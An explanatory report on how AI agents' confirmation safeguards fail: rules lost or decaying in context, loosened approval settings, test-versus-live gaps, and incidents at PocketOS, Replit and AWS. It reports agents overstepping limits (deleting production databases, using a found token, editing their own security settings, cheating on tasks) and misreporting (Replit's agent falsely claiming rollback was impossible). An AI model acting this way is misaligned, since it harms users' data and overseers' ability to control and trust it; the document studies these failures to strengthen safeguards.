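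With pinning, none of the seven models violated the policy after compaction. The harness added the pinned policy, about 47 tokens, once per compaction. That is less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history, and live histories are usually longer when compaction starts. Pinning 15 unrelated rules next to the relevant one did not produce any violations either.

An agent could also reach 0% by refusing everything, so Chen tested permitted versions of the same actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the limit. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of these, while agents with the policy in their ordinary history completed 90% and wrongly refused the rest. Each figure is based on only 84 attempts. Chen suggests that stating a rule explicitly next to the task helps the model identify what is allowed.

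The first step is the hardest to get right, because the harness can pin only what it identifies as a rule. Wang and colleagues built a similar system, in which a small model reads each user message and copies any lasting constraint into a register. The register captured between 90% and 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of history. Compliance in a two-way choice rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. If a single rule matters a great deal, a developer can pin its text by hand to avoid the risk that the system misses it.

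Pinned rules can also exceed the space reserved for them. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases in which the policy text was too long to fit. In 25 of them, a harness with pinned rules continued with an incomplete set and gave no warning. After Santos-Grueiro added a check that the whole set fits before the model runs, the harness halted in all 25 cases instead of continuing with missing rules.

Even when a pinned rule reaches the model intact, it remains text in the context window, and other text there can override it.

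### Rules that weaken while still in the context

A model can also stop following a rule that nobody has deleted. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials with 12 models in a scripted session about a faulty web application. On the second turn, the model read a file with eight rules, three that required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five that forbade something, such as using bullet points. Between 5 and 25 turns into the session, a request for a long report tested all eight. The sessions peaked at about 35,000 tokens, far below modern context limits, so the rules stayed in the model's input throughout.

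Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest decline. The share of its reports that obeyed the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. Every report still contained the incident number, so a monitoring system that checked only for that number would have shown perfect compliance.

The evidence is thin for Gamage's conclusion that models stop following prohibitions as a session grows but keep following requirements. Mistral obeyed three of the five prohibitions in at least 87% of trials at every session length, and the decline comes mainly from the bans on bullet points and code blocks. Another model, Qwen 3.5, often left out a closing tag that the rules required. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of 363 trials. The results do show that some models follow a visible rule less often as a session grows, and that the decline depends heavily on the model and the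 rule.

These are formatting rules, which Gamage chose because software can check them. No one has tested whether a model stops following "never use bullet points" at the same rate as "never delete without asking." Breaking a rule also leaves an example in the model's history, so a model that has used bullet points once may copy them.

Gamage suggests that the requirements lasted because following them gives the model examples to copy. Each reply that includes the incident number is such an example, while obeying a prohibition leaves nothing to copy. A confirmation rule both forbids an action and requires the agent to ask about it. If Gamage is right, repetition would do little to preserve the requirement to ask in an agent that reads messages for hours before its first deletion, because its history contains no earlier question to copy.

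Adding tool descriptions made the decline worse. Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, to otherwise identical sessions. At turn 5, Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point ban was 10% with the extra tools and 60% without them, while Mistral's was 50% with them and 73% without. Extending an agent's scope often involves connecting more tools, which might weaken a written rule even if nobody edits it.

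Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. These intervals are based on when compliance with the bullet-point ban drops to 50%, which is far too late for a rule about permanent deletion.

### Losing a rule and disregarding it

An agent that deletes without asking has either lost the rule or disregarded it. As in Yue's case, the only way to tell which is to check the exact text the model received just before it acted. Pinning the rule would have helped if it was missing from that text, but would have changed little if the rule was there and the model disregarded it.

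A rule's absence from a later summary does not show that the agent broke the rule because it was lost. In the programming tasks that Salle and colleagues studied, agents began to cheat before the first compaction, while all the rules against cheating were still in context. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already doing something forbidden may have little reason to restate the rule in its summary. The rule could therefore be missing because the agent had already disregarded it.

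When Ying and colleagues left the rules in place, agents still broke them in 28 runs (the 9.33% in their table), all from one of the six tasks. We can infer this from the published totals. Agents broke the rules 78 times in that task, but only 50 of its runs combined missing rules with an available forbidden action. At least 28 violations must therefore have happened with the rules in context, and 28 is the total number of such violations across all six tasks.

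In that task, the agent has to recover a missing file using only its own team's resources, and must report the task as blocked if the documented checks cannot recover it. The agent can also reach a source outside those resources. By the same arithmetic, three of the models took the file from outside in 28 of 30 runs when the rule was visible to them, while the other two did so in none of their 20. The three models may have broken the rule because they could obey it only by reporting failure, whereas in the mailbox task the agent could obey and still hand over a list.

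An agent waiting for approval from someone who doesn't answer similarly cannot finish its task without breaking the rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such conflicts, reproduces this by having the person leave and the harness prompt the agent again whenever it stops. Developers commonly add an instruction to continue until the task is done, which conflicts with an instruction to wait. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) describes two cases from OpenAI's evaluations in which the rules made the agent's objective impossible and the agent was built to keep working towards it.

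The first factor in the formula for an unapproved effect, the chance that the agent goes ahead without asking, can be split along the same line:

P(goes ahead) = P(rule missing) × P(goes ahead | rule missing) + P(rule present) × P(goes ahead | rule present)

Figures from separate studies can illustrate how much pinning might achieve. Suppose a rule has a 64% chance of surviving compaction, the rate for process instructions in real coding sessions. Suppose also that an agent goes ahead in 55% of cases without the rule and in 9.33% with it, as in the study by Ying and colleagues.

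- Without pinning: 0.36 × 0.55 + 0.64 × 0.0933 ≈ 0.26
- With pinning that captures 95% of rules: 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.0933 ≈ 0.12
- With perfect pinning: 0.0933 ≈ 0.09

The numbers come from different models and tasks, so they don't predict the rate for any real agent, but they do show why a written rule can be necessary without being sufficient. Without the rule in context, most models cannot tell that this user wants to be asked, and many act without asking. With the rule in context, the remaining risk depends on the model and on how much the rule interferes with the task. Better pinning cannot reduce that remaining risk, which is the reason to put an enforced gate between the model's call and the account.

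## How approval settings are loosened between testing and live use

An enforced gate keeps working when the model loses a rule, but it covers only the actions listed in its settings. Systems administrators use the term "configuration drift" when a running system's settings gradually move away from those that somebody approved or tested. In a typical case, a group of servers starts out identical. One administrator changes a setting by hand to fix an urgent fault, and another updates half of the machines. Both have reasons for their changes but don't record them, and after a year no two servers match, which nobody intended.

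Approval settings can drift in the same way. Suppose a team tests an agent that asks before every shell command, payment and deletion, but six months after launch it asks only before payments. The model and written instructions haven't changed, and a reader of the test report would conclude that the agent still asks before deleting. In the earlier formula for an unapproved effect, the chance that no gate stops a deletion has risen from near zero to near one. Some of the changes below happen in a single step, so they aren't strictly drift, but they also make the live settings differ from the ones the team tested.

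### Settings that users loosen themselves

Most of the evidence comes from programming agents, because their makers document approval settings in detail. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Cursor all have a switch that approves every action automatically, according to Docker's *YOLO Mode*. Gemini CLI users can toggle it mid-session with a keyboard shortcut. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

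Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that rules forbidding a tool still apply when Claude Code users bypass permission prompts. Claude Code also still asks before dangerous uses of the deletion command `rm`, although users can turn off that prompt too. LangChain's *Approval modes* describes a programming agent whose users can keep a looser mode for later sessions by saving Auto as the default. Auto replaces the person's decision with what LangChain calls an authorization heuristic, which LangChain warns does not guarantee safe actions.

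A standing approval, such as "always allow", covers future requests as well as the current one, and it is often much broader than the user probably intended. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex displayed a shell script and offered to run it and stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files in place. A user who accepts also approves later uses of that command to rewrite other files.

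Rules that allow a programming language are broader still. If a user tells Claude Code never to ask about Python, the agent can do anything a Python program can do, including deleting files. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports figures of 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for interpreter rules that allow nearly as much, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules.

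These approvals tend to accumulate, because each prompt gives the user a chance to add one and usually nothing reminds the user to remove one. They also may not reflect what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve out of fatigue.

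A standing approval can also bypass a confirmation step that a developer wrote separately. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a developer can supply a function that asks a person to approve each request. Anthropic warns that the toolkit approves calls to tools on the allowed list before it reaches this function. A function that works correctly may therefore never run. The toolkit logs a warning about some of these conflicts, but it does not detect allow rules that come from settings files.

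An approval setting loosened for one task can stay loosened after the task ends. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. In one, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Permissions granted in a test environment carry a similar risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees paid less attention to requests there. If a team reuses the test settings file on a live system, it carries over permissions that the same people might have refused on a live account.

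Agents can loosen the settings themselves. Zhong and colleagues cite three reports in which agents with free access to a project changed the editor's security settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that always asks for confirmation before an agent writes outside the user's workflow and data directories, because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings.

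### Changes that come with an update, a schedule or a sub-agent

A software update can change how actions are approved even if the team leaves its settings alone. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before it ran commands or modified files. From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides instead. Users with a pinned default kept it. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. If a team tested in July with the default setting and went live in September, a classifier would have replaced the person who approved actions during testing.

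The classifier checks actions, but it isn't a confirmation safeguard because no person approves them. This doesn't necessarily make the agent more dangerous. Auto mode ignores rules as broad as the Python one, so for many users it checks commands that previously ran without any check. Whether human confirmation persists depends on how the team expressed the requirement. Anthropic notes that explicit "ask" rules still produce a prompt in auto mode, so a team keeps its confirmation step for deletions after the update if it wrote such a rule, but not if it relied on the default.

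Nobody is there to approve actions during a scheduled run, so the harness has to either block an action that needs approval or let it through. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the old default of requiring approval meant that users couldn't start a large task and walk away, and some developers responded by bypassing permission checks altogether.

In auto mode, Claude Code normally turns to the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an unattended run has no interface for this, so the process ends. This prevents further actions, but those the classifier had already allowed took effect without a person's approval. LangChain offers its Auto mode only in interactive sessions, not in unattended runs.

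A main agent can delegate part of its work to sub-agents, which do not always follow its approval settings. Google's *Sub-agents (experimental)*, documentation for Gemini CLI, warned that sub-agents operated in "YOLO mode" and might run tools without individual confirmation. CoderLegion's *Google Brings Subagent Architecture to Gemini CLI* reported the same default. Google may have changed it since, but under that default, a user who had confirmed every command in a test without sub-agents would not be asked to confirm commands run by sub-agents in live use.

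A written rule can also get lost when a main agent delegates a task to a sub-agent. Each sub-agent has its own system prompt and context window, according to Google's *Subagents*, so it receives an instruction such as "ask me first" only if the main agent passes it on. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside a sub-agent, so a task the user never requested looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it. In LangChain's agent, delegation itself may need approval.

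### Two ways into one trading account

B2Trader, a trading platform from the brokerage software supplier B2Broker, has a built-in chat assistant that asks the user to confirm each trade. An outside agent can also connect to the account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to agents. B2Broker's *Full-access safety* says the full-access version of this connection has no confirmation for individual actions.

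| Way into the account | Can the agent trade? | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in chat | Yes | Each trade |
| Full-access connection | Yes | The connection, on a consent screen |
| Read-only connection | No, because it has no trading tools | No trades to approve |

Suppose a trader makes 60 trades in a month through the chat assistant, which asks for confirmation before each one, so persistence is one. The trader then connects a personal agent with full access. Counting only confirmations required by B2Trader's own software, persistence drops to zero. The account and the money are the same, and the model could be too, but the confirmation step was part of the chat software and protected only trades made through the chat. The trader's own agent software might still ask before each order, but that depends on settings that B2Broker does not control.

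B2Broker still sends the trader its usual notifications after an agent places, cancels or closes an order, but a filled order cannot be undone. If the trader withdraws consent in the account console, the agent can keep using its current access token until the token expires, so B2Broker recommends disconnecting the agent as well.

### The Kiro disruption at Amazon

When something goes wrong on a live system, it can be hard to tell which setting was responsible. In mid-December 2025, part of AWS suffered a disruption that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, Amazon's programming agent. The newspaper based its account on four unnamed people and said the disruption lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild an environment.

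Amazon disputes much of this. It says the event briefly interrupted one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It attributes the event to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argues that the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also rejects the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. AWS told The Stack (*AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*) that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action and that users configure which actions it can take. It added that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

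Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* adds that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

Amazon calls the event "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", but it could be both. The broad role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why nobody stopped the deletion, given that Kiro asks for approval by default. The engineer may have approved the deletion, approved a vaguer request without realising what it involved, or configured Kiro not to ask. One of the newspaper's sources said the engineers let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which fits the last explanation best but does not rule out the others.

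Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which addresses the missing approval as well as the role. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The case shows that permissions on a live system were broader than their owners believed, but neither side describes how AWS had tested Kiro, so it is unclear when that mismatch arose.

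### How the number of requests drives loosening

A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each request needs very different amounts of time in a small test and in live use:

- 20 requests a day × 15 seconds = 300 seconds, or 5 minutes
- 2,000 requests a day × 15 seconds = 30,000 seconds, or about 8.3 hours

At an assumed 15 seconds each, 20 requests take a reviewer five minutes, but 2,000 take more than a full working day. A reviewer with only half an hour for those 2,000 would have 0.9 seconds for each. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group of participants took an average of 142 seconds to decide on 18 simulated actions, or about 8 seconds per action. Even at that pace, 2,000 requests would still take about 4.4 hours.

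A team whose live agent produces too many requests can add reviewers, slow the agent down, read each request less carefully or stop requiring approval for some of them. The last two options avoid extra staffing and delay. Less careful reading doesn't change the settings, so an audit of the configuration would not detect it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. In their survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

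In 80 of the 290 misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the user approved a request that did not reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These numbers don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it caused no harm.

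### What acceptance rates show about review

Automatic approval becomes steadily more common as Claude Code users gain experience, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of a report by Anthropic. New users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and users with around 750 sessions use it more than 40% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic attributes the rise partly to growing trust and partly to users adjusting a restrictive default to their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start, in which case experience changed their behavior less than the figures suggest.

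Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to notes on the report at jc-aiwiki. Some users therefore seem to replace approval with supervision, stepping in when they see something wrong. This works when a long programming task heads in the wrong direction, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes effect within a second.

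Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% in its engineering account of auto mode and 97% in August 2026. It considers the 97% figure a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, since users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of permission requests.

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers read the requests. If two in every 100 requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would accept 98% and a reviewer who never reads anything would accept 100%. The rejection rate for plans doesn't show this either, because a user who has already corrected a plan has less reason to object to the commands that carry it out.

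To measure how carefully people review requests, researchers need to include some that they know are bad and count how many the reviewer refuses. Spending no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones would also suggest careless review, as would refusing fewer dangerous requests as the number of prompts grows.

In one test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

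This is much stronger evidence of careless review than the 97%, although the setting probably made the testers less careful. They worked in an environment the researchers had prepared, where a mistake could not damage anything belonging to the testers. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so people overseeing a live company system might catch more. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

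Yan's participants did considerably better. All 113 worked outside the software industry and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Two differences in design may explain much of the gap. Yan described each action in plain language instead of showing a shell command, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused, so participants had reason to stay alert. Bad requests are rare in live use, which makes it closer to Anthropic's test.

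Yan also tested two ways of asking participants for approval less often. In one, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant. In the other, participants set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
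|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model, then the participant | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The participant's standing rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People with fewer prompts did not review them better, so the number of prompts was not the whole problem. Participants with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Participants in this group explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected already, though Yan did not test that explanation. The sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens after weeks of prompts.

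Survey evidence suggests that developers who review their agents' code carefully are not much more careful about approving their agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Overall, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve requests with less scrutiny, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate.

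Developers in this survey who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve without close review than those who knew of none (70% versus 43%). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven action types. These findings are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general. Salerno and colleagues found more selective habits, as 76.6% of their respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests.

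### The dispute over approving each action

Anthropic argues for automated screening on the grounds that a human reviewer would realistically be tired rather than attentive. Its test supports this: the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Adding the testers' review to the classifier would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted everyone.

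Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people who choose different modes may do different work, and a mode with more harmless sessions flagged would show a lower rate even if it prevented no harm.

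The classifier's errors are one argument for keeping a person in the decision. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. The user could settle the question with one answer. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

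Monitoring after the fact has a similar limit, since it can cut short a series of bad actions but cannot reverse a payment. It also requires somebody to do it, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

Much of the disagreement disappears if a person approves only the actions that cannot be undone. If one in 100 of the 2,000 daily requests is irreversible, the person reviews 20 a day, which takes five minutes. *PegasusAI Studio* applies a version of this idea. Its agents edit files in the user's own workflow directories without asking, but they always ask before submitting a workflow to run, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

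Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes more of an agent's actions reversible. It keeps the agent's changes separate until the user reviews and accepts them, so the user approves actual effects instead of unfamiliar commands. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate of 99%. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's decision. The method cannot hold back a trade or an email, because those take effect outside the file system.

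Both designs depend on software that correctly identifies which actions are irreversible. Filters that check only a command's text often get this wrong, and they contributed to 52 of the 290 misuse reports. Asking reviewers about fewer actions does not guarantee good decisions either. When Yan asked participants about every action, 12 of 34 approved permanently deleting a timesheet, although their task did not call for it. The content of an approval prompt may matter more than its frequency. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes in their agents' code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. This is only a correlation, but it suggests giving reviewers specific details to check, such as the names of the files an agent is about to delete.

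## What differs between a test environment and a live account

A team can move an agent to a live account with every setting unchanged and still lose a safeguard, because it tested the agent only in the test environment. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, gives the example of resetting a database, which is routine in development but can be catastrophic in production. If an agent resets a test database without asking, testers have no reason to record a missed confirmation, though the same behaviour would count as one on a live database. According to *SABER*, few benchmarks check whether a model uses cues to recognise which environment it is in and adjusts its behaviour.

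*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) points out that most agent safety benchmarks also run in simulated or custom-built environments instead of the software that developers deploy. Its own 580 scenarios run on production frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex. There, 52 to 57% of stronger models' failures came from leaving out required tool calls. An agent prone to such omissions could also skip human approval if it has to call a tool to request it.

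### Data that a test account does not contain

A large live inbox can trigger the compaction that removes a written rule. The amount of data also affects safeguards that stay in place. Workato recommends confirmation because its agents sometimes fill in details that are plausible but wrong. In one of its examples, a user mentions two ticket numbers in the same conversation and the agent updates the wrong ticket. If a test account has only one open ticket, the agent can't make that mistake and the reviewer gets no practice catching it.

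The confirmation screen can also be harder to understand in a live account. Workato advises builders to check that it displays readable values and not internal IDs. A tester who created three records probably knows which one is number 88213, but someone responsible for 40,000 customer records may approve a deletion without knowing whose record it is. The agent still asks every time, but approval is a much weaker safeguard.

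### Approvals that the test supplies or leaves out

An automated test needs something to answer the agent's questions, usually a script or a second language model that plays the user. A script that answers "yes" to everything can show that the agent asks for confirmation, but not that it would stop after a refusal or keep waiting if nobody replied.

Simulated users based on language models are more varied than a script, but they are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 human participants on 165 tasks. The simulated users were excessively cooperative and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. This is only indirect evidence about confirmation, because the comparison concerned task success and feedback. But a real user might answer a confirmation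 request with "ok, but not the invoices" or "which ones?", which an agreeable simulator may never do. An agent that takes either reply as a yes will go ahead without approval.

Simulated services can also behave differently from real ones. Suppose a team tests a payment agent against a dummy bank that accepts every payment immediately, while the real bank holds large payments until the customer confirms them. The team has then tested what the agent does after a payment succeeds, but not what it does while one is pending. Conversely, the test version can have a confirmation step that the live interface lacks.

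Some test modes leave out the approval step. Workato tells builders that Test mode doesn't replicate the confirmation flow and that they can check it only through a real conversation in the chat interface, preferably from an account other than their own. Presumably, then, a skill looks the same in Test mode whether confirmation is on or off, and a builder who forgot to turn it on wouldn't find out by testing there.

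In Workato's product, a skill that requires confirmation does not run when another workflow assigns the agent a task, because nobody is present to confirm. This is safer than running it without confirmation, but a team that has tested only in the chat may find that its scheduled jobs do nothing. Workato suggests building a second skill for automated use with another kind of approval, such as sign-off by a manager. A team under pressure to get the jobs running could build the second skill without the approval.

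### The PocketOS deletion

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, events went as follows:

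1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tries out changes before they go live.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a volume. A volume is a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
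4. It sent Railway a single request with the token, the ID of a volume and the operation `volumeDelete`.
5. Railway's interface for software, its API, carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's customers lost three months of reservations, and on Saturday morning they had no record of the people arriving to collect cars.

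Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's account a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Crane claims that every Railway token has full powers and that customers had requested narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab disagrees, listing tokens limited to a single workspace, project, or environment within a project, but he concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced one with access to the whole account.

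A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab describes where workspace and project tokens work but mentions no limit on what they can do there. If PocketOS had restricted its token to the production environment, where its live domains presumably were, the agent might still have been able to delete the production volume. A token restricted to staging would have kept the agent away from live data, but PocketOS could not have used it to change live domains.

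Ordinary tests would probably not have revealed the agent's access to the token. An agent working in staging normally has no use for a domain token, so it could complete many tasks without using one. But the agent could use any credential it found on the machine, including this one, which PocketOS had not deliberately given it.

Whether a deletion could be reversed also depended on how it was made. A person who deletes a volume in Railway's dashboard has 48 hours to reverse the decision, but the API deleted volumes immediately. This difference predated the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained it to a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS lost its own. A team that practised deleting and restoring a volume in the dashboard would have wrongly concluded that its agent could also undo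 a deletion made through the API.

### The recovery and the dispute over responsibility

PocketOS first went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

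The deletion therefore turned out to be reversible, but PocketOS could not reverse it alone and ran its business for two days as though the data were gone. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, but considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they are part of its architecture and affect every customer. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token caused the deletion by calling an old endpoint that lacked the usual delay. Many users on X thought PocketOS was equally to blame, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

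These explanations are mostly compatible. All three conditions set out earlier for an unapproved effect were met: the agent went ahead without asking, the token allowed the deletion, and no gate at Railway stopped it. Each party emphasises the conditions that somebody else controlled. Railway added a delay to API deletions and promised to make each token's access level clearer, which suggests that it accepts part of the criticism.

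Crane describes the project's written rules and Cursor's advertised protections, but he doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running terminal commands, or whether anyone approved this one. If PocketOS had turned on automatic approval, Cursor's prompt was switched off rather than bypassed, and that setting would be part of the cause. The case is good evidence about Railway's API, which had no confirmation step on this route, but much weaker evidence about Cursor's approval prompts.

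### Why the agent's confession does not explain the deletion

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the principles it had violated and wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this reply a confession and treats it as the agent's testimony. Futurism cautions that his account is not wholly reliable because it relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

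The model wrote this apology after the deletion, when asked about it. It may still have had its earlier messages in context, but it had no separate record of what caused its tool call. It could have written much the same apology if it had misread a file or never considered which environment the volume belonged to, so its use of the word "guessed" doesn't establish that it guessed.

The rule the text quotes about destructive actions forbids destructive git commands, which are commands for managing versions of code, unless the user requests them. Its wording does not cover a request to Railway's API, though a sensible reader would extend the rule to deleting a database. The agent may therefore not have had a written rule that plainly required it to ask.

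As in Yue's case, a record of what the model had read would be better evidence, especially of where it found the volume's ID. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the ID of a production volume came up in a staging task. Staging and production may have shared the volume, which would mean the team had not fully separated its environments. Or the environments may have been separate, and the agent picked the wrong volume and had a token that let it reach production.

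### Replit's shared database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's programming agent. At the time, Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr had not realised this.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes, and had repeated it many times, with eleven warnings in capital letters by SaaStr's count. The freeze was a written rule that Replit offered no way to enforce. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, traces the loss to `npm run db:push`, a command that changes a database's structure. Developers routinely run such commands on test databases, but here any command meant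 for the test database also acted on the live one.

The agent then falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data. The lesson in the slides is that an agent's own report is not evidence, which applies equally to the PocketOS confession. According to heise online, Lemkin described the app as only a demo, although the data was real. He estimated that he lost about 100 hours of work.

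Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible (Fortune, 2025). Replit responded by giving apps separate development and production databases, at first in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The agent could disregard the rule that was previously in place. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy.

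The two databases are still connected in one way. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the production database. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them. The user now approves these changes as a batch at publication, and the agent may have made some of them days earlier. Replit warns, for example, that a renamed column loses its data if the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked. A user who clicks through the prompts without reading them can still lose live data because of something the agent did in development.

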